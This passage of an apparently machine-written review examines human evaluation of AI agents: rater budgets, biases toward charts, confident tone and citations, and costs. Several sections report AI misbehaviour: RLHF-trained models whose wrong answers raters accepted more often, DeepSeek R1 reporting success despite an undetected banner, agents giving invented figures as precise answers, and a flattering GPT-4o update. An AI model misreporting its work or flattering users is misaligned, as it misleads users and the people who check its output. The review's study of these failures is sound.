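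Homan and colleagues, by contrast, found that even five to ten responses per item are often too few to compare two models reliably, and that with a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results.

The best way to divide a rating budget between items and raters per item depends on what researchers measure. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Forest vs Tree*, using simulations based on real ratings of short texts. They simulated a pool of raters, a model whose answers followed the same distribution as the raters', and a slightly worse model. They then looked for the smallest budget needed to tell the two models apart reliably, testing budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings with one to 500 raters per item.

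| Texts | Smallest budget, matching the most common answer | Smallest budget, matching the full range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Social media comments, rated for toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot conversations, rated for safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Texts rated for offensiveness in 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

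A single rating can't show that opinion is split six to four, so measuring the range of opinion requires many raters per item. But when the total number of ratings is fixed and models are compared only on the most common answer, adding raters per item can make the comparison less reliable. In one simulation with 2,500 toxicity ratings, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time with one rater per item, but only 23% with 250. With 250 raters per item, the ratings covered only ten items, and both models' most common answers usually matched the raters'.

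Korn and Welty recommend rating more items when the goal is a majority verdict, and using more raters per item, often more than ten, when the goal is to measure the range of opinion. They also say that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers divide them well between items and raters. These numbers are tentative, partly because Pandita and colleagues did not test their results on newly collected ratings, which would have cost too much. When they looked for the narrowest confidence intervals instead, the best number of raters per item for measuring the range of opinion fell to between five and seven in the three datasets above. Most of the evidence for using many raters also comes from one group of researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology.

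In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowdworkers helped test explanations of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. The researchers calculated the expected error for different ways of splitting their budget between inputs and raters, and chose 90 inputs per neuron with only two raters for each.

The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, point out that earlier simulations treated the ratings of one item as unrelated to those of the next, even though the same person usually rates many items and a harsh rater is harsh on all of them. In the toxicity data, each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments. Once the simulation accounted for this, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by their most common answers rose from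 500 to 2,500. Researchers can make this correction only if they record which rater gave each judgement, and many public datasets omit this information.

Spreading the work over many people also has a drawback. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that when there are few pairwise comparisons in total, dividing them among more judges can make the ranking worse, because the method has too little data on each judge. With plenty of comparisons, more judges improve the ranking.

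The choice between adding tasks and adding raters per task is different for agents' work than for short texts. Adding a task requires another agent run and often hours of preparation, which favours having more raters judge existing work. But each additional rater has to study the brief and the files from the beginning, which favours fewer raters. To compare agents' average scores, researchers can reasonably assign one rater to each of most tasks and three or more to each task in a random subset, so that they can still measure agreement.

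Using one rater per task is a poor choice when success is rare, because that rater's false passes can outnumber the real ones. Adding a second and third rater will correct this, but adding tasks will not, since the mistakes grow in proportion. Researchers can save most of the expense by having the extra raters review only the deliverables that the first rater passed, provided they also check a sample of the failures.

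## What raters reward and what they miss

Good charts, a confident tone or a long list of citations may lead most raters to make the same mistake, and a majority vote can't correct it. Researchers can look for such influences by comparing the work that won votes with the work that lost.

### What DSArena's users preferred

DSArena's users gave reasons for their votes in 1,751 comparisons. They ticked "more complete" in 60.9% of these, "more accurate" in 48.5%, "better charts" in 31.8% and "faster" in 11.1%. People don't always know why they prefer something, so Sun and colleagues also measured nine features of each analysis and tested which predicted the votes.

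Simple win rates are a poor guide. The analysis that took longer to produce won 69.3% of the time, but stronger language models may both run for longer and reason better. To separate the two effects, Sun and colleagues added the features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b₁ − b₂ + Σ aⱼzⱼ)))

As before, b₁ and b₂ are the strengths of the two models, and d is any advantage of position A. zⱼ is the difference between the two analyses in feature j, in standard deviations of the logged counts, and aⱼ is the weight of that feature. Because the formula already includes each language model's general strength, a feature gets credit only if it helps predict which votes that model wins.

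The odds ratio, exp(aⱼ), is the factor by which one standard deviation more of a feature multiplies the odds of winning:

| Feature | Win rate of the analysis with more | Odds ratio, tested alone | Odds ratio, all nine together | 95% interval for all nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.51 | 1.68 | 1.36–2.14 |
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.29–1.99 |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.68 | 1.58 | 1.34–1.91 |
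| Generated files | 67.2% | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.01–1.57 |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | 1.48 | 1.08 | 0.74–1.55 |
| Words | 68.3% | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.52–1.26 |
| Pages | 50.4% | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.45–1.14 |

An analysis with more figures has a 63% chance of beating an otherwise evenly matched one (odds ratio 1.68). Wordier reports also won more often, but this advantage disappeared after accounting for the other features, so users seem to have rewarded what the longer reports contained rather than their length.

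These results don't prove that adding charts wins votes, because the formula controls for the language model but not for the quality of each analysis. A model that analyzed one dataset unusually well may also have drawn more charts of it, and the formula would then attribute to the charts votes that the analysis won. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare votes on otherwise identical reports with and without charts.

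### When charts and correctness conflict

Sun and colleagues also had three AI judges vote on 500 of the comparisons without knowing which models had produced the reports. Each judge agreed with the user in 66% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these (15 of 37), while the three judges chose it in 67.6% to 78.4%. One of the disagreements concerned a survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as death or equipment failure. The user preferred the report with stronger charts, but two of the judges preferred the other. They said this was because it handled cases in which the event had not yet happened and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

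With so few cases, the 95% interval for 15 out of 37 runs from about 26% to 57%, so users may have been just as likely to choose either report. AI judges also decided which report was more correct, and a judge tends to vote for the report it considers correct. Perhaps more surprisingly, the judges still chose the other report in 22% to 32% of these cases.

The broader comparison may overstate the gap between users and AI judges. In the 500 sampled pairs, users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time and the AI judges did so 56.7% of the time, a gap of 13 points. But across all 2,038 votes, the users' rate was only 57.2%, close to the judges' rate. A random sample of 500 would hardly ever be so far off, so the sample seems to differ from the other votes in some way.

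The AI judges chose the analysis with more tool calls 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for users. Their rankings of the 12 models correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.455 to 0.643, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of that difference is due to chance, because each model appeared only about 83 times in the 500 comparisons.

### Confident wording and persuasive arguments

Researchers studied how style affects raters before agents were common. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in texts written by language models and another group score the texts' overall quality. Factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write more assertively or more cautiously. They carefully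 checked some of the texts themselves and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, although this could partly be because good answers sound more assertive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes the problem worse. They trained models with rewards designed to imitate human judgements, then had people check the models' work. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text and ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In the two text experiments, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70%. For programs it rose from 30% to 48%, even though raters spent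 slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Many of the faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in this training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The software had cut the texts so short that the model could not have known the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, never saw the texts, so it could only reward arguments that sounded plausible. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not use human raters.

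Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It has less effect on the finding that raters, even with the text in front of them, accepted most of the wrong answers when the arguments were persuasive.

Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews research on this tendency and mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

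### Citations as a sign of quality

Newer studies have examined citations, which are common in agents' research reports. A citation is useful only if the source supports the claim, and checking that takes time. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on AI models that search the web, estimated how much each kind of citation helped an answer win. The effect was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, where 0 would mean no effect. Voters apparently noticed the citations but didn't check what they said. *OmniScientist* (2025) likewise found that literature reviews with more citations received higher preference scores, even if they discussed each source only briefly.

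Other voters were more careful. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, users preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Longer answers also had a smaller advantage there (an effect of 0.141) than on Chatbot Arena (0.25) or Search Arena (0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer but more diverse citations and penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

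Raters can see a mismatch with the reference list on the page, but they have to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant. This difference may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. People who ask scientific questions probably know more of the sources, so it would be wrong to assume that citations impress every group of raters equally.

### BrowserArena's ranking of web agents

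*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on agents that use live websites. It recruited people through Prolific in the UK, the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and paid them about $8 an hour. Each person proposed a task that required visiting websites, such as finding the last train from Cardiff Central to Barry Docks. Two randomly chosen models then attempted the task using the same browsing software.

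The user then saw both answers, a written record of each agent's steps and an animation of its browser. They marked each step as correct or incorrect against the goal the agent had set for that step, and explained what had gone wrong. Finally, they voted for one agent or a tie. Anupam and colleagues approved 213 responses but kept only 109, from 98 people, because of system outages, missing logs and invalid responses.

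The comments on individual steps revealed failures that votes alone would not have shown. Software grouped similar comments, and the researchers chose three recurring problems to study further: captchas (puzzles meant to block bots), pop-up banners, and going directly to a web address instead of searching first.

DeepSeek R1 ranked first of the five models, although it was the only one that could not see images and had to work from the page's text and code. To study pop-ups, Anupam and colleagues gave every model 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy banner. An AI judge then read the agents' trajectories:

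| Model | Detected a banner | Reported completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 53.75% |
| o4-mini | 91.25% | 23.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.75% | 7.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.75% | 3.75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 2.5% |

Anupam and colleagues conclude that R1 "consistently misleads users about pop-up banner closure". The figures support only the narrower claim that R1 never detected the banner and still reported success in over half of the tasks. The AI judge recorded what R1 reported, not whether its answer was right. Text hidden behind a banner can still be in the page's code, so some of R1's reports may have been true.

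It is also unclear whether misplaced confidence helped R1 win, because the ranking came from other tasks and each model appeared only about 44 times. But a voter may well choose an agent that reports success over one that reports that a banner blocked it, without checking.

A second group of raters judged 25 of the tasks from the same records and animations, making 165 judgements. Their majority verdict matched the original vote 63.2% of the time, and individual raters agreed with one another 57.6% of the time. With ties excluded, these figures rose to 100% and 83%.

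The new raters agreed perfectly with the original votes, but on at most 25 tasks, and they took only 57 seconds on average to decide. In that time they could read two answers and glance at the animations, but hardly check a long browsing session. If an agent falsely reported success, both groups could easily have believed it.

### Why long runs are hard to check

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

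An agent's final answer often doesn't show the step where the agent went wrong. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised a web agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the child's price, so it estimated one and still gave a precise sum of money as its final answer. Only three of the participants noticed the estimate.

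Raters can also rely on a written summary instead of checking the work itself. In another task, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participant could have seen the error in the browser window, but reading the log was easier.

Even raters who follow the agent's steps may check only that the steps make sense. In a second study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the process, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a sensible plan plausibly distracts people from how badly the agent carried it out.

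The problem grows with the length of the run. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, reports that agents must track requirements and evidence over hundreds of steps, and that they often submit work without correcting errors they had already noticed. A rater could find such an error in the trajectory, but only by reading the right few lines.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured where this kind of checking fails. In the study, 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet fixed just 28 of 71 defects. In 79% of the failures with a recorded confidence rating, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

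In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond the required tests, but in 23 cases this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant. One program, for instance, ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error immediately, because the total should have been zero, whereas rerunning the original example would not have revealed it.

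### Presentation as part of quality

Users who preferred the better charts were arguably not making a mistake. The person who asked for a report has to use it, and a correct analysis that nobody can follow is of little use. Sun and colleagues point out that users often want to find the main results quickly, and that charts and tables help them do so. An AI judge that rewards every stated limitation may undervalue a report that explains its findings well.

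This is convincing when both reports are sound. If two analyses correctly find that the same promotion raised revenue at the bicycle shops, the one with a clear chart for each shop is better, and the owner is the right person to judge that. It is much less convincing when the chart shows a wrong result, because good presentation makes the error more persuasive.

DSArena's votes can't be used to tell whether a voter knew about an error. An owner might knowingly accept a small error in return for a report that the staff will understand, or might not know the error is there. Only the first case is a preference for presentation over correctness.

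### Reducing the errors

Statistical control for style is the cheapest remedy because it uses votes that researchers already have. Suppose agent A wins 60% of its votes against agent B, and A's reports contain more figures than B's by one standard deviation. A's odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. Dividing these by 1.68, DSArena's odds ratio for that difference in figures, gives 0.89 to 1, so we would expect A to win 47% of the votes if both agents' reports had the same number of figures.

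The adjustment reversed the result but may not have made it more accurate. It removes the credit for charts that explain the data as well as for decorative ones. It also can't detect wrong numbers in either report. Publishing both the original and adjusted rankings is reasonable, since a large difference between them would show readers that style matters a lot.

There is only weak evidence that giving raters more time helps them catch defects. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But repairing a defect also takes time, so the extra minutes may be a result of finding it rather than the reason it was found. More time also won't help a rater who keeps repeating the same uninformative test.

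Raters may also be more alert to errors just after seeing an obvious one. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect holds up, evaluators who plant errors to keep raters alert will have to plant them often.

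Better access to evidence has also done little so far to improve accuracy. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the agent's record. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1% (from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48). Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6.

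One likely reason is that the display relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Raters need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent, such as the original sales file and the dates of the promotions.

There is somewhat better evidence that expertise helps. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39.1%, and even advanced programmers fixed only 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so evaluators should look for subject knowledge rather than heavy use of agents.

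An expert may still be the wrong person to decide which report is more useful. A statistician could check both bicycle shop reports against the sales file while the owner votes without seeing the findings. The owner could then read the list of errors and vote again. If the owner switched to the more accurate report, that would suggest that presentation had hidden a problem. An unchanged vote can count as an informed preference.

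## What human annotation costs in money and time

Experts miss fewer errors than beginners, but they charge more and are harder to find. The bill for an evaluation grows quickly because most of its parts multiply:

cost = N × r × K × h × w + F

N is the number of tasks, r is the number of times the agent attempts each task, K is the number of raters per attempt, h is the hours each judgement takes, and w is the hourly pay. F covers recruiting, training, platform fees and adjudication (settling disagreements between raters).

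Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on 40 sales analyses, with two attempts at each. Three raters each spend half an hour on every report and earn $50 an hour. Their time costs 40 × 2 × 3 × 0.5 × $50, or $6,000. Testing a second agent costs another $6,000, although the evaluator doesn't have to train the raters again.

F can be large, and parts of it grow with the size of the study. On the DevAI panel, the debate took up a third of the 86.5 hours. Obtaining the tasks also costs money. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 finished projects from freelancers at an average of $41 each, about $22,500 in total, and discarded more than half.

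Annotators' pay varies widely. BrowserArena paid its raters about $8 an hour, while *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

### GDPval's human grading

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI models on professional work, is one of the most expensive human evaluations so far. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task went through at least three human reviews. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* estimates that the benchmark took hundreds of experts and "likely millions of dollars".

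For the published results, Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. They recruited more experts from the same occupations to rate the work. Each rater received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average.

Raters judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly.

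The comparisons were only partly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the filenames but didn't edit the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A rater who recognised a model could have let their opinion of it affect the ranking. Favouritism towards OpenAI, which ran the test, probably didn't decide the result, because a competitor's model won.

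Two experts agreed 71% of the time. Other experts later re-rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables and preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of these ratings. One rater per deliverable would therefore have given unreliable verdicts on individual tasks.

Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three raters judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. At one hour each, they take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person. The true figure may be considerably higher, because experts needed 109 minutes on average the first time they judged a given task. At that rate, the total would be about 3,600 hours.

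Patwardhan and colleagues value those 109 minutes at $86, using the median wage in each occupation. That is about $47 an hour, so rating one model would cost between $94,000 and $170,000. They note that median wages probably understate what such experienced people charge. At $100 an hour, even the lower estimate of 2,000 hours comes to $200,000 per model, or $1.4 million for the seven models they tested. Ranking several models' deliverables in one sitting would have reduced these totals somewhat.

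Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now runs the same 220 tasks without human raters. Its first version used Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In the current version, one of three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) judges each comparison. Each model being tested attempts a task once instead of three times.

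Artificial Analysis's biggest omission is the human professional's deliverable. It compares models only with one another, so its ratings can show that one model beats another but not whether either is as good as a professional, which is what GDPval was designed to measure. Patwardhan and colleagues offered their own automated grader, but they did not consider it a full substitute for human experts and still recommended using them.

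### What other evaluations cost

Grading can take even longer when raters have to inspect code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code and running the experiments. Its rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, about 416 per paper. In early trials, an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt.

Starace and colleagues estimate that human grading costs $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. This is probably too low, because 12 hours allow only 1.7 minutes per requirement, and Starace and colleagues wrote requirements that could take an expert up to 15 minutes each to check. If every requirement took the full 15 minutes, grading a paper would take 104 hours.

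HUMAINE, a study in which members of the public compared chatbots, is at the low end of the range. Participants earned £9 an hour for sessions of about 15 minutes, or about £2.25 per person.

The table covers only the cost of the raters' time. The PaperBench row shows what human grading would have cost, since Starace and colleagues used an AI judge for their main results.

| Evaluation | Rating work | Hours | Cost at the original rate | Cost at $100 an hour |
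|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, one model | 1,980 comparisons of at least an hour | 2,000 or more | $94,000 or more, at $47 | $200,000 or more |
| PaperBench, one model | 60 attempts, one rater, 12 hours each | 720 | $72,000, at $100 | $72,000 |
| Remote Labor Index, one agent | 240 projects, three raters, 11.4 minutes each | 137 | – | $13,700 |
| DevAI, three agents | 165 deliverables, three raters, then a debate | 86.5 | $1,297.50, at $15 | $8,650 |
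| HUMAINE, one participant | One session | 0.25 | £2.25, at £9 | $25 |

DevAI looks cheap mainly because its cost estimate assumes a wage of $15 an hour, which few people able to find bugs in AI software would accept. The Remote Labor Index is cheaper than GDPval largely because its raters could stop at the first fatal flaw. If they had used the full 20 minutes allowed, the total would have been 240 hours. As agents improve and fatal flaws become rarer, the hours should rise toward that total, and the cost with them.

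Raters have often cost more than the agents they judged. Running OpenAI's o1 on one PaperBench paper cost about $400, and grading the result was estimated to cost three times as much. In the original Remote Labor Index, an agent's deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, while having three raters judge it at $100 an hour would have cost $57. The gap had narrowed by July 2026, when agents on the index had budgets of $50 or more per project, so evaluators can no longer assume that extra attempts are almost free.

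### How many votes are enough

The number of judgements an evaluator has to buy depends on how precise the result must be. If an agent wins a share p of n independent votes, the 95% margin of error is

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

Estimating a vote share near 50% to within ±2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 3.84 × 0.25/0.0004, or about 2,400 votes. Halving the margin to ±1 point quadruples that to about 9,600, while a margin of ±5 points takes only 384.

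Even 2,400 votes are too few to detect a two-point lead reliably. If agent A would win 52% of votes in the long run, its measured share will fall below 52% about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead, the evaluator needs about 4,900 votes, found by replacing 1.96 in the last formula with 1.96 + 0.84. An arena for chat replies can collect that many. GDPval's comparisons take an hour and cost $47 each, so 4,900 of them would cost about $230,000.

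These formulas assume independent votes, but GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model include nine for each task, and those nine are not independent. A model that does the wrong work for a task may lose all nine. If the correlation between comparisons on the same task is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 8 × 0.3, or 3.4. The 1,980 comparisons then give the same precision as about 582 independent ones, and the margin of error near 50% is ±4.1 points instead of ±2.2.

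One comparison on each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set would give a margin of ±2.7 points. Every task would be new to its rater, so at 109 minutes per comparison the work would take about 2,400 hours, not much more than the lowest estimate for the original design. The 0.3 is an assumption. This design would be better only for estimating how a model performs on professional work in general, and it would leave no way to measure agreement between raters.

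### Comparing many agents

If researchers compare every agent with every other, k agents form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. DSArena's 12 models form 66 pairs, and 24 models would form 276. Collecting 2,400 votes on each of the 66 pairs would take 158,400 votes. DSArena received 2,038 votes in four months, or about 17 a day. At that rate, collecting 158,400 would take about 25 years.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't need votes on every pair of agents. Researchers can also compare every agent with a common reference, as Patwardhan and colleagues did with the human professional's work. The cost then grows in proportion to the number of agents.

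Comparing a new agent only with a human baseline, rather than with every other agent, can save a lot of rating time. Raters for the Remote Labor Index took an average of 17.4 minutes to compare two agents' deliverables. At that rate, three raters would need about 3,100 hours in total to compare all 15 pairs of six agents on all 240 projects. A seventh agent would add six pairs and 1,250 hours, but comparing it only with the freelancers' work would take 137 hours.

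A common reference has two drawbacks, though. If two agents' win rates each have a margin of ±2 points, the difference between them has a margin of about ±2.8, since both measurements contribute error. If nearly every agent loses to the reference, as in the original Remote Labor Index, the results barely distinguish one agent from another.

Researchers also need fewer votes if they choose matchups as the votes come in. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a vote gives about the gap between two agents is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first agent wins. That product is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.09 when one agent wins 90% of the time, so measuring the gap to within ±30 rating points takes about 515 votes for the even match and 1,430 for the uneven one.

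Artificial Analysis uses this approach for its version of GDPval. It first spreads each model's comparisons evenly over tasks, judges and opponents to get rough ratings. Then it prioritizes pairs with similar ratings, while still balancing the tasks. Human evaluations could use the same procedure and reuse each stored deliverable in many comparisons without rerunning the agent.

The savings would probably be smaller with human annotators. Close comparisons are harder, so they may take longer and produce more disagreement. The evaluator also has to wait for one batch of votes before choosing the next matchups, which delays the result. And because each agent mostly meets opponents of similar strength, its share of wins will move towards 50% and stop being useful by itself.

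Choosing which items people judge can also save money. Unell and colleagues estimated how well an AI judge's scores matched human scores without having people score every text. They drew 20 random subsets of the texts and chose the one on which several AI models agreed with the judge about as much as they did on the full set. People then scored only that subset. This method needed 32.5% fewer human scores than choosing texts at random, and in a medical example it saved $1,041.67 in experts' time. It assumes that the models' agreement with the judge is a good guide to people's, so it could work poorly where people and models notice different faults.

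### Why more money doesn't always make it faster

Inefficiency is a separate problem from cost, because a well-funded evaluation can still take months. The time it takes depends on the slowest group of raters:

elapsed time = preparation + longest of (Hᵢ / (nᵢ × aᵢ)) + adjudication

where Hᵢ is the number of hours of judging needed from group i, nᵢ is the number of raters in it, and aᵢ is the hours each can work per week.

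GDPval needs 45 comparisons per occupation for each model. If each comparison takes an hour and three experts in an occupation can each work five hours a week, they finish one model in three weeks and seven models in 21 weeks. Hiring more experts shortens this, but they must first be vetted and trained. Accountants also can't fill in for nurses, so a shortage of experts in one occupation delays the full evaluation.

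Results may be out of date by the time human annotation is finished. Claude Opus 4.1 fell just short of the professionals in GDPval's original results, and Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with them soon after the benchmark's release. On the Remote Labor Index, the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 21% in about a year. A developer can't wait three weeks to learn whether yesterday's change improved an agent, and will probably use automatic tests even if they measure less of what matters.

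Human evaluations are also hard to rerun. When a researcher found faults in the grading program for CORE-Bench, Anthropic could correct them and test its model again. But if human raters misunderstand an instruction, the evaluator has to pay for every affected judgement again. The original raters may remember their first answers, and new raters may have different standards.

The same difficulty arises when an evaluator tests a new agent a year later. Suppose the new agent passes 32% of tasks and the old one passed 25%. If the new raters are more lenient, the new agent may be no better. To check, the evaluator can mix some of the old agent's deliverables with the new ones. If the new raters pass 30% of the old work, most of the apparent gain came from the change of raters. Including 50 old deliverables, with three raters spending half an hour on each, adds 75 hours of work.

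### What low pay does to raters and results

Many online jobs pay a fixed fee per task, which the employer calculates from an expected time. If HUMAINE's £2.25 session took a careful rater 25 minutes instead of 15, that rater would earn £5.40 an hour, while someone who clicked through it in five minutes would earn £27. A fixed fee therefore means lower hourly pay for raters who take more time to check their work, and if the employer underestimates how long the task takes, raters aren't paid for the extra time.

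Evaluators may also have to throw away some of the work they pay for. The cost of a usable judgement is therefore the pay per judgement divided by the share of judgements that pass checking. BrowserArena discarded nearly half of its approved responses, partly because of technical faults, and this nearly doubled the cost of each response it kept.

Less accurate raters are more expensive than they look. Suppose each rater identifies the better of two reports with probability a, and otherwise picks the worse one. If agent A's report is really better in a share p of cases, A's expected share of votes is

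1/2 + (2a − 1)(p − 1/2)

If raters are right with probability a, their errors multiply A's lead by 2a − 1, so the number of votes needed to detect it grows by about 1/(2a − 1)². Raters who are right 90% of the time reduce the lead to 0.8 of its true size, and raters who are right 70% of the time reduce it to 0.4, so the evaluator needs four times as many votes from the second group. If both groups take equally long per vote, paying the first $48 an hour costs the same in total as paying the second $12.

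This calculation favors the cheaper raters because it assumes their errors are random. Extra votes can't correct an error that most of them share.

Higher pay doesn't guarantee accuracy either. It helps if it attracts people who know the subject or gives annotators time to open the files, but it does little about vague instructions or poor training, which an employer could fix without raising pay.

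Cheap, untrained raters are also the easiest to replace with automatic methods. RAND, a research organisation, found that in several cases an automatic method graded at least as accurately as non-experts while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. An evaluator with a small budget may do better to hire a few experts for the judgements that need them than to hire many people who can't check the work.

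### Is a wrong decision more expensive?

A company that puts a bad agent in charge of its accounts could easily lose more than the $200,000 it might have spent on testing. This is a good argument for human annotation, but it has limits. An evaluation is worth its cost C if

(q₀ − q₁) × L > C

where L is the loss from a wrong decision, q₀ is the chance of making one without the evaluation, and q₁ is the chance with it. If L is $5 million and a $200,000 evaluation lowers the chance from 20% to 10%, it saves $500,000 on average and is clearly worthwhile. If spending another $200,000 lowers the chance only from 10% to 8%, it saves $100,000 and is not.

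The argument also requires raters who can tell a good agent from a bad one. If they all overlook the same fault, or if their preferences differ from those of the company's customers, q₁ may be barely lower than q₀ no matter how much the company spends.

The largest financial losses may come from rare, severe mistakes, but a win rate does not show how severe a mistake is. When experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables in GDPval, they called roughly 3% catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of how much money AI could save do not include the cost of such mistakes.

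Checking for catastrophic errors can take fewer judgements than measuring one agent's small lead over another. If 1% of an agent's deliverables were catastrophic, the chance of finding none in n independent deliverables would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 300. An expert who checks 300 deliverables and finds no catastrophic errors can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, provided they would have recognised one. A company worried about such errors should probably pay for those 300 checks before it pays for 2,400 votes on which agent people prefer.

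The people who would benefit from an evaluation often can't afford it. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* calls GDPval's approach "prohibitively expensive" for anyone without OpenAI's resources. When a university group's results help other people avoid losses, the group receives none of the savings, so it can't use them to hire raters. AI developers and companies that sell evaluation therefore pay for much of this work, and they may prefer some questions to others.

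A smaller organisation can still test agents on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, by the standards they expect of people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong and colleagues say the evaluation took more work than most standard benchmarks, but an employer deciding whether to use an agent would learn more from it than from an average over 44 occupations.

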